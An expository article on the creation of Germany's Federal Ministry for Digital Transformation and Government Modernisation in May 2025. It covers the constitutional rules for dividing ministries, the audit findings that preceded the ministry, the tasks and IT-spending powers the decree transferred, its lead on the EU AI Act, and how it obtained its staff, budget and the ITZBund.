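# The founding of Germany's digital ministry in 2025 and the powers it received

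## Why Germany created a digital ministry

The Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, BMDS) is responsible for Germany's digital policy, much of the federal government's information technology and the reform of public administration. Chancellor Friedrich Merz created it on 6 May 2025, the day he took office, and gave it tasks that had belonged to the Chancellery and five ministries. He chose Karsten Wildberger, a business executive, to lead it. Earlier governments had set aside several billion euros to move the administration online and pool its computers, but the country's auditors judged the results poor. The way German governments divide their work partly explains those results.

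### How ministers share out the work

Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Chancellor sets policy guidelines, and each minister runs their own ministry independently within them (the departmental principle, or *Ressortprinzip*). The cabinet decides certain matters collectively, including disputes between ministers. Dietrich (2024) explained in a statement for the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that either the minister's autonomy or the cabinet's collective authority applies wherever the Chancellor's guidelines do not. Because ministers have this autonomy, a ministry could, before 2025, commission its own software for online forms even while the interior ministry was paying for a shared version.

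Many subjects involve several ministries, one of which takes lead responsibility (Federführung), the right and duty to draft the law or policy and negotiate it with the others. The lead ministry cannot simply overrule the others, so a draft normally reaches the cabinet only after the ministries concerned have settled their differences. Where two ministries share the lead, they have to agree with each other before negotiating with the other ministries.

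The Chancellor can reorganise the ministries alone, in practice by organisational decree (Organisationserlass) and without a vote in parliament. In a 2016 paper, the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, derived this power from Article 64 of the Basic Law. Under section 9 of the government's rules of procedure, the Chancellor sets the outlines of each minister's remit. Every Chancellor must appoint a finance minister, a justice minister and a defence minister, because the Basic Law presupposes those three, but the law otherwise leaves the division of ministries open. Merz's decree, published in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, as *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), cites section 9 and took effect immediately.

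Giving one minister authority over other ministries' IT is harder than founding a ministry. *Die Ausgestaltung des Amtes eines Chief Information Officers des Bundes* (2014), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, examined whether a federal minister could serve as chief information officer for the whole federal government, as the finance ministers of Bavaria and Hesse did for their state governments. The objection was that the other ministers would lose their independence in IT matters, against the wording of Article 65 of the Basic Law. The federal government had avoided this difficulty by leaving IT to voluntary cooperation in a council of the ministries. But the paper noted that ministers' independence, known as the departmental principle, has limits. The Chancellor's guidelines may narrow a minister's remit as long as they do not empty it, cabinet decisions can bind a minister, and the Chancellor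 may settle disputes where two remits overlap. The paper concluded that a federal minister could probably take on the role. If so, the obstacle to central control was more political than constitutional.

### Digital policy before 2025

In 2014 the federal commissioner for information technology was a state secretary (a senior official) in the interior ministry. In March 2018 Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed Dorothee Bär to the new post of state minister for digital affairs in the Chancellery. A state minister in the Chancellery has no ministry and no vote in cabinet, so Bär could coordinate and persuade but could not direct the ministries that held the budgets.

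Merkel's successor, Olaf Scholz, instead renamed the transport ministry the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport by a decree of 8 December 2021. According to *Zuständigkeiten für Digitalpolitik innerhalb der Bundesregierung*, a parliamentary question from the conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, the renamed ministry lost responsibility for video games to the economy ministry, while the strategic steering of federal IT moved from the Chancellery to the interior ministry. The federal data centres stayed under the finance ministry. Most of the state's own IT was therefore outside the new digital ministry's control.

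That ministry did get the lead on a new digital strategy, which the cabinet was to adopt on 31 August 2022. The strategy's advisory board produced the *Abschlussbericht Digitalstrategie* with DigitalService, the federal government's in-house software company. In it, the board complained that the government was still pursuing digital measures without an overarching goal or a binding plan. It also found no clear criteria for the "lighthouse projects" that the strategy singled out.

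### What the auditors found

The fullest account of the faults comes from the Federal Court of Auditors (Bundesrechnungshof), the independent body that audits federal spending. It sent two reports to the Bundestag's budget committee on 8 and 11 July 2025, two months after Merz founded the ministry, so neither can have prompted his decision. But both reports draw on audits from earlier years, some of which had reached the government in 2020 and 2021, and nearly every finding concerns the period before the ministry existed. The new ministry appears mainly as the recipient of recommendations and the author of one reply.

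The Bundesrechnungshof's audit report *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (11 July 2025) found that the government's digital strategies were collections of projects, most of which the ministries already had under way, with no analysis of why Germany lagged. The government updated its 2018 strategy five times without adding such an analysis. Many goals were so vague that the government could not fail to meet them. One target for 2025 was the "ongoing harmonisation" of online platforms. Only 24 of 200 federal authorities had made their services accessible through the shared federal portal, yet this exceeded the government's target. Another project, a common employer brand, was meant to make the federal administration more attractive to work for. The monitoring system recorded it as successfully completed, although nobody had set an indicator of attractiveness.

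The digital ministry (BMDS) promised to manage by results in future but defended some of the old goals as clear enough. On harmonisation, it cited the federal portal. The auditors replied that the strategy had never mentioned the portal, which seems hard to rebut.

The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, blamed the growth of parallel IT projects on shared services that arrived too late. In early 2017 the government decided to develop a single account that people could use to identify themselves to federal, state and local authorities. The Online Access Act, passed that year, required authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022, but the government had no version of the account that satisfied the act until the summer of 2021. In the meantime, federal authorities, states and municipalities had built their own accounts, which the federal one is now gradually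 replacing. A shared chatbot platform took even longer, from a decision in January 2018 to a text-based product in January 2025.

From 2018 to 2023 the government budgeted 3.5 billion euros centrally for the Online Access Act, and individual ministries could add their own money. The federal government gave the states about 500 million euros for online services that one state would develop and the others would reuse. It had not checked beforehand whether these services would be economical, and most ended up unused or usable only in a single state or municipality. The federal government also spent more than 90 million euros on the Smart-eID, a way for people to prove their identity by phone without holding their identity card against it. The project failed, which the interior ministry had considered the most likely outcome as early as 2021.

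Scattered responsibilities do not explain all of these problems. The Smart-eID failed although the interior ministry knew the risk, and a new ministry could also ignore such a warning. The departmental principle played a much larger part in the problems described in *Zentrale IT des Bundes* (2025), the Bundesrechnungshof's report of 8 July. The report covers ten years of a project to pool the federal authorities' IT, above all at the ITZBund, the central IT service provider, which then belonged to the finance ministry. The cost estimate rose from just under 1 billion euros to over 3 billion. In 2019 the government reorganised the project, and it gave up its aim of sharply reducing the number of data centres and server rooms from more than 1,300 by the end of 2022.

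A council of state secretaries from all the ministries made the strategic decisions, and it had to be unanimous. The project's guiding ideas included the "equality" of the ministries, and the auditors thought that equality in a centralised system inevitably leads to stalemate. From early 2023 into 2024, for example, the ministries argued over whether a new steering body should act like a company's management or like its supervisory board. The council also could not enforce the decisions it did make. It had required every authority on the government network to follow a set of security rules. The interior ministry knew by October 2018 that many were breaking them, and more than six years later 52 of 106 authorities and institutions still did not fully comply but remained connected to the network.

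In November 2024, a board of the ministries' IT officers had to divide scarce money among shared projects for 2025. The interior ministry wanted to fund a planning tool that would have helped it compare the ministries' IT plans, spot duplicate projects and see the whole IT budget. The board voted for a list that left the tool out. The auditors recommend replacing unanimous decisions with majority ones, but this board already decided by a two-thirds majority. Majority voting alone would not have secured the tool's funding, because the ministries voting were the ones it would have put under scrutiny. The auditors' other demand, for central steering with the right to intervene in the ministries, would address this problem more directly.

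The interior and finance ministries responded to this report because the government had not yet worked out the details of carrying out Merz's decree. They disputed several findings, including that they depended on outside contractors, but accepted most of the recommendations.

Rebecca Lenhard and other Green members of the Bundestag wrote in July 2025 that split responsibility for digital policy had also repeatedly led Germany to abstain on central EU digital laws, or left it without an agreed position. They made the complaint in the preamble to a parliamentary question, which parliament printed with the government's answer, *Neuordnung der Digitalpolitik* (Bundesregierung, 2025). Abstaining has the effect of voting against a law wherever the EU's Council of ministers decides by qualified majority. The Greens had been part of Scholz's government, so they knew the problem from inside. But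 they named no particular law and the government did not respond to the point, so this is the least documented of the complaints.

### The argument over a separate ministry

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, made the most detailed case. Its paper *Digitalaufsicht und Verwaltungsmodernisierung*, published in April 2025, treated the ministry's creation as settled and argued about its design. Bitkom thought the ministry would have little force without responsibility for the core subjects, rights of coordination, a power to review other ministries' plans and an adequate budget. It described departmental autonomy as a structural blockage and proposed that expert units below the ministry build digital services and supply them to everyone, using money that the various ministries had until then held separately. Bitkom represents more than 2,200 companies, many of which sell to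 the state, and it also asked for a strong role for private suppliers. Its explanation of the blockage is nevertheless close to the auditors'.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the political foundation close to Merz's Christian Democratic Union (CDU), had compared three models in *Digitale Zukunft gestalten*: a ministry exclusively for digital affairs, one with a wider remit, and a transitional arrangement. It recommended the first and cited Estonia, Denmark, Singapore and Taiwan as examples of what a digital state could look like.

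The Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat, a cross-party group for state reform, also supported a digital ministry. Its founders were the media manager Julia Jäkel, the former ministers Thomas de Maizière and Peer Steinbrück, and Andreas Voßkuhle, a former president of the Constitutional Court. The group's *Zwischenbericht* of March 2025 (Jäkel, de Maizière et al., 2025) placed the ministry within a larger programme of reform. The coalition agreement adopted many of the group's recommendations, according to Stiftung Mercator's *Initiative presents final report on state reform*.

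The rival view was that digital policy concerns every ministry, so it should be coordinated rather than assigned to one of them. Scholz's government took this view. In a paper on its division of digital tasks, the Bundesregierung (2022) called digital policy a cross-cutting task that affects every ministry and said cooperation between them was indispensable. Merkel's government had preferred to coordinate from the Chancellery, which has the advantage of being close to the chancellor, the only person who can set guidelines for ministers. Neither government's record gives the case for coordination much support. The auditors criticised the Chancellery's coordination of the digital strategy in November 2021, and they later found many of the same weaknesses in the strategy that Scholz's government produced.

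A more practical worry is that a reshuffle takes time and money and may leave the new ministry as isolated as the old units were. Bernhard Lasotta, a member of the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg, raised this worry about integration policy in 2016. His state had set up a separate integration ministry in 2011 and dissolved it five years later. Lasotta criticised inefficient and confusing structures and argued that no isolated ministry could manage a cross-cutting task. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quoted him in a 2016 paper on a possible federal ministry for migration. They thought no one could judge in the abstract whether a separate ministry works better, since that depends on its remit, its money and the rules for working with other ministries.

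The worry about time was partly justified for the digital ministry. Eleven weeks after the decree, the BMDS was still negotiating with the other ministries over its staff. Despite this worry, the Greens, then in opposition, called the ministry a potentially important step, provided that it received a clear structure, adequate resources and real authority to steer.

### Merz's promise and the choice of Wildberger

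Merz's CDU promised a digital ministry in its manifesto for the February 2025 election, arguing that "the state needs clear responsibilities", as Global Government Forum's *Germany establishes dedicated digital ministry to accelerate progress* (2025) reported. The CDU, its Bavarian sister party CSU and the Social Democrats adopted the promise in the coalition agreement they presented on 9 April. They combined digital affairs with state modernisation and committed to drawing up an ambitious reform agenda for the administration within the year.

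On 28 April Merz's party named Wildberger as the future minister. He has a doctorate in physics and had worked as a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group and as a manager at T-Mobile, Vodafone, the Australian telecoms company Telstra and the energy group E.ON. Before joining the cabinet he led Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. His career suited the tasks of promoting fibre-optic networks and unifying a scattered IT organisation, but it had given him no experience of the bargaining between ministries that had often stalled his predecessors' plans.

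## What the decree of 6 May 2025 transferred and what it left elsewhere

Merz's decree rearranges most of the federal government in 18 parts, two of which set out the powers of the new ministry. Part XII lists the tasks that the BMDS took over, and Part XIII gives it a say over other ministries' IT spending. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt consists mostly of headings without definitions, and some of the headings are just the names of old departments. Bitkom's *Für ein echtes Digitalministerium* (2024) listed units from which a government could build a digital ministry, including the interior ministry's department for digital administration and the transport ministry's department for digital and data policy. The decree uses almost the same words for both.

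| Previous holder | Tasks transferred to the BMDS | Exceptions named in Part XII |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellery | Strategic foresight; behavioural science and citizen-centred policy; basic questions of digital policy | None |
| Interior | Digital administration, including management of the Online Access Act; the law of digital administration; "digital society", including information technology; general IT procurement; steering of federal IT and its security; federal networks and network strategy; cybersecurity in the federal administration | Passports, identity cards and identity management; statistics; integrity, corruption prevention and sponsorship; the Federal Academy of Public Administration; the interior ministry's own data policy; the security authorities' requirements for the networks |
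| Transport | Digital and data policy; digital infrastructure | None |
| Economy | Better regulation and cutting bureaucracy, at national and European level; digital policy; the law on using data; digital economy; data availability; digital sovereignty; "investment reviews"; the Digital Summit | Postal policy |
| Finance | The IT service provider ITZBund; the sovereign cloud | The ITZBund's work as a federal tax authority |
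| Justice | The office for cutting bureaucracy, better law-making and the National Regulatory Control Council; the lead on implementing the EU AI Act | None |

### What the tasks involve

The interior ministry gave up the most. The BMDS now manages the Online Access Act, so it negotiates with the states over how public services go online. It also drafts the law on digital administration and can therefore propose changes to the act. It sets the direction for the IT and networks that federal authorities share and for how they buy hardware and software. It is responsible for the cybersecurity of the federal administration's own systems, but not for protecting companies or private users.

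The transport ministry handed over the departments for digital policy and digital infrastructure. The infrastructure department deals with broadband, mobile coverage, radio frequencies and the move from copper to fibre, as heise online's *Digital Minister wants to make Germany the "driving force of Europe"* explained in May 2025. The economy ministry handed over responsibilities including the EU's Data Act, which regulates access to data from connected products. The BMDS also took over support for the digital economy, efforts to make Germany less dependent on foreign technology (digital sovereignty) and the Digital Summit, a conference of government and industry.

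The BMDS took over the task of cutting bureaucracy, which had been divided between the economy and justice ministries. It can now propose simpler rules across the government and take part in EU work on better regulation. It also houses the secretariat of the National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that checks what draft laws will cost the people and authorities that have to comply with them. The coalition thus chose a broader ministry than the one proposed by the industry association Bitkom, whose 2024 paper argued that a digital ministry should deal only with digital policy.

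The digital ministry took over the sovereign cloud (cloud services that the state can use without losing control of its data) and most of the ITZBund from the finance ministry. The division of the ITZBund took longer to settle.

Two of the three tasks that the decree moved from the Chancellery are small and analytical. Strategic foresight is the study of long-term developments that could affect policy, and the behavioural scientists examine how people deal with the state's rules and services. The third task, basic questions of digital policy, concerns the government's overall direction. The Chancellery has units that mirror each ministry and coordinate its work with the rest of the government. heise online reported that the unit for digital policy was moving to the BMDS and called this a downgrade. The report proved at least partly wrong, because the Chancellery's organisational chart of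 5 December 2025 included a group for digital affairs and state modernisation, with a separate unit for digital policy (Bundeskanzleramt, 2025). The department above that group was still in the chart issued in June 2026 (Bundeskanzleramt, 2026). Merz therefore gave up the lead on digital policy but kept staff who follow it for him.

Under Part XVIII, every transfer includes the European and international side of a subject unless the decree provides otherwise. The BMDS therefore prepares Germany's position in Brussels on the laws it leads on. This removes the shared lead as a cause of the abstentions the Greens complained about, but the BMDS must still reach agreement with other ministries.

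Part XIII requires the BMDS's approval for all significant IT spending by the direct federal administration, that is, the ministries and the authorities under them. Legally separate bodies such as the Federal Employment Agency fall outside it. The decree also exempts

- the defence ministry and everything under it,
- the security and police tasks under the interior ministry,
- the Federal Intelligence Service, and
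- the tax administration under the finance ministry.

It leaves the details to an agreement. According to heise online, only the finance ministry had previously held such a power over the others.

### The puzzle of the investment reviews

One item on the economy ministry's list, *Investitionsprüfungen* or "investment reviews", is hard to interpret. The term normally refers to the screening of foreign takeovers, in which the government can block the purchase of a German company on security grounds. Read literally, the decree moved this power to the digital minister.

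In practice, the economy ministry kept the power to screen foreign investments. *Germany's FDI Review in 2025* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes a record number of screening procedures in 2025, based on the ministry's published statistics. The ministry was still working to shorten the reviews and cleared 40 percent of first-phase cases within 30 days. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* tells investors to notify the economy ministry before they acquire 10 or 20 percent of the voting rights in a company in certain sectors. The digital ministry's organisational chart (BMDS, 2026), current as of 1 May 2026, has no division for investment screening.

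The decree lists the item between digital sovereignty and the Digital Summit, so the item may have been meant to cover only BMDS contributions to reviews of digital companies. However, the wording does not limit it in this way.

### What stayed with other ministries

The exception for identity documents matters because many online services have to verify who is applying. The interior ministry kept passports, identity cards and "identity management", a term that could cover digital identity as well. By May 2026, however, the BMDS had one division for identity services and the digital wallet, an app in which people can carry official credentials, and another for trust services and digital identities. The interior ministry now seems to be responsible for the official documents, and the BMDS for the digital services that use them.

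The decree does not mention the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency. heise online reported that legal oversight of the BSI would stay with the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, while the BMDS would become responsible for some of the agency's tasks. The Greens and the liberal FDP had wanted to make the BSI largely independent of the interior ministry because the ministry is also in charge of police and security authorities, whose wishes can conflict with the best possible protection of computer systems. The new coalition dropped the idea. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, has since also become the federal government's chief information security officer, a role that the BMDS includes in its organisation chart.

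Data protection also stayed with the interior ministry, although the BMDS received the law on using data. The internet industry association eco objected to the decree, saying that separating the two would hold back the data economy. This is plausible, since opening up data often requires deciding whether the data are personal. The BMDS later set up a division for "data protection and data use", so it has staff for both subjects, but the division's name does not establish that the ministry now has the lead on data protection law.

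The economy ministry kept legal supervision of the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), whose duties include regulating telecommunications and energy networks. So although the BMDS can write telecommunications policy, it does not have sole control of the agency that carries it out.

In digital matters, the research ministry gained more from the decree than it lost. Part X transferred to it from the economy ministry the development of digital technologies, the High-Tech Agenda (the government's programme for key technologies) and SPRIND, the federal agency that funds breakthrough innovations. It also received gigafactories, the very large computing centres planned for training AI models, from that ministry. Satellite communication went to the research ministry, although the rest of digital infrastructure went to the BMDS. Consumer protection, including in online trade, moved from the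 environment ministry to the justice ministry.

### Who is responsible for artificial intelligence

Before the decree, no ministry was in charge of AI as a whole. According to Bitkom's 2024 paper, the research ministry was responsible for the national AI strategy. Two ministries shared responsibility for the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk and prohibits some uses. The English translation of heise online's report calls them the economy ministry and the "Consumer Department". The latter was almost certainly the justice ministry, because the decree transfers the lead on the act away from that ministry and adds consumer protection to its remit. heise online reported that the arrangement had repeatedly caused annoyance and slow coordination, especially over Germany's position in the EU.

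The decree gives the BMDS sole lead on the AI Act, which the economy and justice ministries had shared. Part XII mentions the act only under justice. The decree does not explain this, but the most likely reason is that it transfers digital policy and the digital economy from the economy ministry as a whole, which would include that ministry's part of the AI Act. The justice ministry had no comparable block of digital tasks to hand over, so the act needed its own entry.

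The ministry's first test as lead on the EU's AI Act was the national law needed to apply it. Member states had to name supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, less than three months after Merz founded the ministry. The BMDS's draft of the law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), dates from 11 September, after the deadline. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, as Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) noted. The Bundestag passed an amended version on 11 June with the votes of the coalition, while the AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. In the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, an attempt to send the law to the mediation committee failed, as Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the *Gesetz zur Durchführung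 der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) on 28 July, and the law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. The BMDS can hardly be blamed for missing the deadline, but even with one lead ministry, five months passed between its draft and the cabinet's decision.

The law makes the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor of AI systems. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) places the agency's AI work under the specialist supervision of the BMDS. Specialist supervision lets a ministry examine the substance of an agency's decisions, whereas legal supervision, which heise online had reported as belonging to the economy ministry, covers only whether the agency obeys the law. The bill provides for 43 posts at the agency and takes the money from the BMDS's budget, but it puts the posts in the budget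 of the "responsible" ministry, presumably the economy ministry. For AI in particularly sensitive fields such as law enforcement, migration and the courts, the law creates a separate chamber made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents, which may not accept instructions from anyone, including Wildberger.

Other ministries and the states also keep parts of AI supervision. BaFin, the financial regulator, oversees AI in regulated financial business, and state authorities oversee its use by the states' own public bodies and by the media. Authorities that already check the safety of products such as machinery or medical devices generally check the AI in them too. The states wanted more centralisation on this last point than the federal government did. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) records that the Bundesrat asked to delete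 the clause on these product authorities and give their AI cases to the Federal Network Agency, but the clause remained in the final law.

The finance ministry obtained an exception for federal tax authorities. If the Federal Network Agency suspects one of them of breaking the AI Act, it may use its powers only with the ministry's consent. If the agency and the ministry cannot agree by a deadline the agency sets, the case passes to the ministry, which can then end up judging an authority under its own control.

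The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) defended the division of labour on the day the law came into force, saying that the bodies with the most relevant expertise would supervise, companies would keep their familiar contacts, and its new coordination centre would ensure consistent interpretation. Bitkom warned that the states might assess identical AI systems differently. AlgorithmWatch criticised the lack of a compulsory public register of AI used by authorities. Data protection authorities had wanted to supervise the most sensitive systems themselves. The government must evaluate the structure for the first time within 18 months, by late January 2028.

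The BMDS has two AI divisions. One makes AI policy, and the other, under a chief AI officer, deals with the federal administration's own use of AI. The law also allows the ministry to set detailed rules for the agency's "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. The BMDS leads on the rules for AI, but much of the state's support for developing it lies outside the ministry. AI gigafactories and SPRIND, for example, fall within the research ministry's remit.

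### Reactions in May 2025

On 7 May, the day after Merz signed the decree, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, welcomed the ministry's responsibility for infrastructure, AI, digital administration and the digital economy (Bitkom, 2025). He also praised the transfer of the ITZBund and the Digital Summit, and above all the power to approve IT spending. He regretted that the interior ministry would keep the lead on identity management and asked that the BMDS at least be consulted. He called for a strong budget with responsibility for investment and for "a real digital check" on legislation.

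Bitkom's last demand was that the digital ministry be given a veto. The ministry would have to approve every project with a digital element, and would do so only if the project passed the digital check. The government already had a digital check, but Bitkom had described it in 2024 as a set of requirements for the officials who draft laws. As an example of what a veto could prevent, Bitkom cited the temporary return of a rule requiring employment contracts in written form. Part XIII gives the BMDS no such power, because it covers spending on IT and not the content of laws. An entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, Bitkom's *Ausgestaltung des nachgeordneten Bereichs des BMDS* (2025), still included the demand in June 2026.

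Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm with business clients, called the approval right "a clear increase in power" and hoped sufficient resources would follow. But heise online expected the right to cause disputes, because it intrudes on the other ministers' control of their departments. eco asked the Chancellery to quickly provide clarity for the ministry and the agencies under it.

Wildberger did not answer these points one by one when he took over on 7 May. He promised that Germany would become a driving force for digitalisation in Europe, but said that change would come "step by step by step". His closest reply to the worry about money was that central tasks should no longer lose their priority. That had happened at the interior ministry, where his new state secretary, Markus Richter, had repeatedly lost funding for digital projects.

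## How the ministry got its staff, budget and agencies

Merz's decree took effect at once, but the officials and money for the new tasks were still in the Chancellery and the five other ministries. Wildberger's staff had to negotiate with each of them over which posts and budget lines would move. The ministries had until 1 August 2025 to work out the details, which they recorded in written administrative agreements (Verwaltungsvereinbarungen).

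They missed the deadline. On 24 July the Bundesregierung told the Greens in parliament that it could not yet say how many posts would move and when, or how large the BMDS's budget would be. On 1 October the Bundesrechnungshof's *Information über den beabsichtigten Einzelplan 24* (2025) noted that the agreements were still unfinished, so every figure for the ministry's budget was provisional. By then the finance ministry and the BMDS had given themselves more time to change the new budget, until the Bundestag budget committee's final session on the 2026 budget on 13 November.

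The date of each agreement is harder to establish. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), an answer to another question from the Greens, treats the agreements as concluded but gives no dates. The last of them must therefore have been concluded between October 2025 and 6 May 2026, the date of the answer. At that point, 14 posts were still due to move from the interior ministry to the BMDS in the summer.

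### Where the staff came from

Ministries that handed over tasks to the BMDS also transferred the specialists who worked on them, with their posts and running costs. Because the new ministry had no managers or central services such as personnel and finance, the transferring ministries also had to provide additional posts for these functions, known as overhead, equal to 10 percent of the number of specialists transferred.

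The posts that had moved by May 2026, according to the Bundesregierung, were as follows. Fractions are part-time posts.

| Giving ministry | Posts transferred | Overhead posts |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | 289.5 | 24.9 |
| Transport | 128.6 | 5 |
| Economy | 48 | 5 |
| Finance | 41 | 2 |
| Justice | 29 | 2 |
| Chancellery | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 545.7 | 40.5 |

If the first column includes overhead posts, as seems likely, the ministries handed over about 505 specialists and should have added about 50 overhead posts, but they added only about 40. The transport ministry accounts for most of the shortfall, with five overhead posts for more than 120 specialists. In their question, the Greens mention a lower ceiling of 5 percent for other kinds of transfer, which may explain the shortfall. When they asked how the government had checked compliance, it replied only that the ministries had settled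 the details in their agreements.

Forty overhead posts would not have been enough to run a ministry, so in July 2025 the BMDS received 150 newly created posts, at a cost of about 20 million euros a year. The Bundesrechnungshof lists 92 for the central services department, 31 for the communication and strategy department, 14 for the minister's and state secretaries' offices and 13 for approving other ministries' IT spending. In September the budget committee added 25 more, 11 for state modernisation and 14 for a centre of expertise in project management. The BMDS was allowed to estimate how many people its new tasks required, but it promised to show by the 2027 budget which posts it actually needed, and it has to give up the rest.

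The ministry planned to have about 700 posts once it was fully set up. The transferred and new posts total about 720, or 735 with those the interior ministry had yet to transfer, leaving aside any changes in the 2026 budget. The new posts were first entered in the interior ministry's budget, so its figure of 289.5 posts may already include them. That is unlikely, because its overhead would then exceed a quarter of the number of specialists it transferred.

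On 30 April 2026, 109 posts at the BMDS were vacant, which suggests that roughly 610 were filled. The central services department had the most vacancies (36), followed by the top leadership (22) and the department for state modernisation and cutting bureaucracy (20). The department for digital infrastructure, which came over from the transport ministry largely intact, had only three. The federal government attributed the vacancies to normal turnover and the work of building a ministry, and said that many appointments were under way.

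### Where the money came from

The BMDS gets its money from its own section of the federal budget, departmental budget 24 (Einzelplan 24), and from the special fund (Sondervermögen) for infrastructure and climate neutrality. The federal government finances this fund with debt and keeps it outside the regular budget. When the Bundesrechnungshof reported in October 2025, most of the future departmental budget 24 was still spread over the budgets of the ministries handing over responsibilities to the BMDS. The auditors added up the relevant items, shown here in millions of euros.

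| Item | 2025 budget | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Special fund** | **3,977** | **3,112** |
| Broadband | 2,929 | 2,255 |
| Mobile coverage | 367 | 200 |
| Citizen account and Deutschland-Stack | 243 | 256 |
| Modernising official registers | 263 | 194 |
| Digital wallet | 131 | 162 |
| IT services | 45 | 45 |
| **Departmental budgets** | **2,520** | **2,596** |
| ITZBund | 1,533 | 1,609 |
| Digital administration and federal networks | 616 | 658 |
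| Pooling federal IT | 152 | 172 |
| Digital infrastructure | 146 | 107 |
| Other | 74 | 51 |
| **Total** | **6,497** | **5,709** |

(The Deutschland-Stack is a planned set of shared standards and IT components for federal, state and local government.)

Two figures circulated for the ministry's budget (see table). The draft for 2026 was 5.7 billion euros, while 6.5 billion euros appears to be the total for 2025. The decrease comes almost entirely from lower spending on broadband and mobile coverage.

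Much of the special fund's money replaced spending from the regular budget. The regular budget set aside 2.2 billion euros for digital infrastructure in 2024, but only 146 million a year later, because broadband and mobile coverage had moved to the special fund. The previous government also left unspent 934 million of the 4.8 billion euros it had planned for 2024 for tasks that later went to the BMDS. Most of the unspent money was meant for digital infrastructure.

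The final 2026 budget was smaller than the draft had suggested. *Der Digitalhaushalt 2026* (Bertschek, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research institute ZEW and the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, estimates that the BMDS manages about 4.5 billion euros. Just over two thirds of this came from the special fund, which leaves at most 1.5 billion for departmental budget 24.

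For 2027, the budget committee approved 1.52 billion euros for departmental budget 24, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026) reported on 17 November 2026. That is 72 million more than the government had proposed, so the draft was about 1.45 billion. Bitkom calculated that the draft was around 6 percent above the previous year's budget, which puts the 2026 figure at just under 1.4 billion. Bitkom also gave a total of 10.5 billion euros for "digital affairs" in 2027, including the special fund. This is more than twice what the BMDS managed in 2026, but Bitkom does not say that the ministry will manage all of it.

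The largest item in departmental budget 24 is 501 million euros for protecting the federal government's IT systems. Since March 2025, the Basic Law has exempted such spending, defence and some other items from the limit on new debt once their combined total exceeds 1 percent of economic output. The Bundesrechnungshof noted that the government can in principle borrow without limit for IT security, and it asked for a clearer definition of which spending qualifies. With this exemption and the special fund, borrowing could finance about four fifths of the money the BMDS managed in 2026.

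The ministry's finances are less secure than their size suggests. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) warns of a funding gap when the special fund ends in 2036, because software still has to be operated and licensed after the investment is over. Bitkom's members would gain from permanent funding, but Bertschek and colleagues also found no plan for paying these costs once the fund ends. They added that money from the fund was being paid out slowly.

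The BMDS did budget more fully for one smaller item, the federal share of FITKO's costs. The federal government runs FITKO with the states to carry out joint IT projects. Its share for 2026 was 56.6 million euros, but the draft budget contained only 9.8 million. The budget committee asked the BMDS to include the whole share in future, and Bitkom lists 56.6 million in the draft for 2027, unchanged from 2026.

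### Dividing the ITZBund

The ITZBund was the most valuable thing the decree promised the BMDS and the hardest to transfer. The government had created it in 2016 by merging the IT providers of the finance, transport and interior ministries. Its spending rose from 440 million euros in 2016 to 1.58 billion in 2024 as it took on more of the authorities' computing.

Transferring the ITZBund was difficult because it is legally a federal finance authority, and Article 108 of the Basic Law assigns the administration of federal taxes and customs duties to these authorities. The ITZBund develops and runs almost all the IT of the federal finance administration, including systems that the federal government and the states depend on for their tax revenue. If the whole organisation had moved to the BMDS, work that the constitution reserves for the finance authorities would have left the finance ministry.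 The decree therefore made an exception for that work, and the finance ministry was to set up a new provider for its tax and customs systems.

The formal split does not itself divide the shared data centres, networks and staff. The Bundesrechnungshof said that the finance ministry needs direct access to reliable infrastructure, and that the two ministries must not endanger what the pooling of federal IT had already achieved. The pooling is still under way, with 77 authorities scheduled to move their IT to the ITZBund in four waves by the end of 2028. The auditors also warned that critical systems might fail the authorities in an emergency, because the finance ministry had decided in 2024 to build less backup capacity into the shared platform than planned.

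In October 2025 the two ministries were still negotiating, and it was unclear how much of the ITZBund's 1.6 billion euros would move. Later budgets suggest that most of it did not. Departmental budget 24 came to just under 1.4 billion euros in 2026, less than the ITZBund alone was due to cost. The government's draft for 2027 sets the budget at 1.45 billion euros. The items Bitkom lists account for about 1.16 billion of that, and the ITZBund is not among them. That leaves less than 300 million euros for everything else, including the ministry's staff and buildings.

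The draft budget for 2027 awkwardly gives the BMDS 220 million euros to continue pooling the authorities' IT at the ITZBund, whose main funding is apparently still in another ministry's budget. The budget does not show which ministry supervises the ITZBund, since a ministry can be responsible for a body that another ministry pays for.

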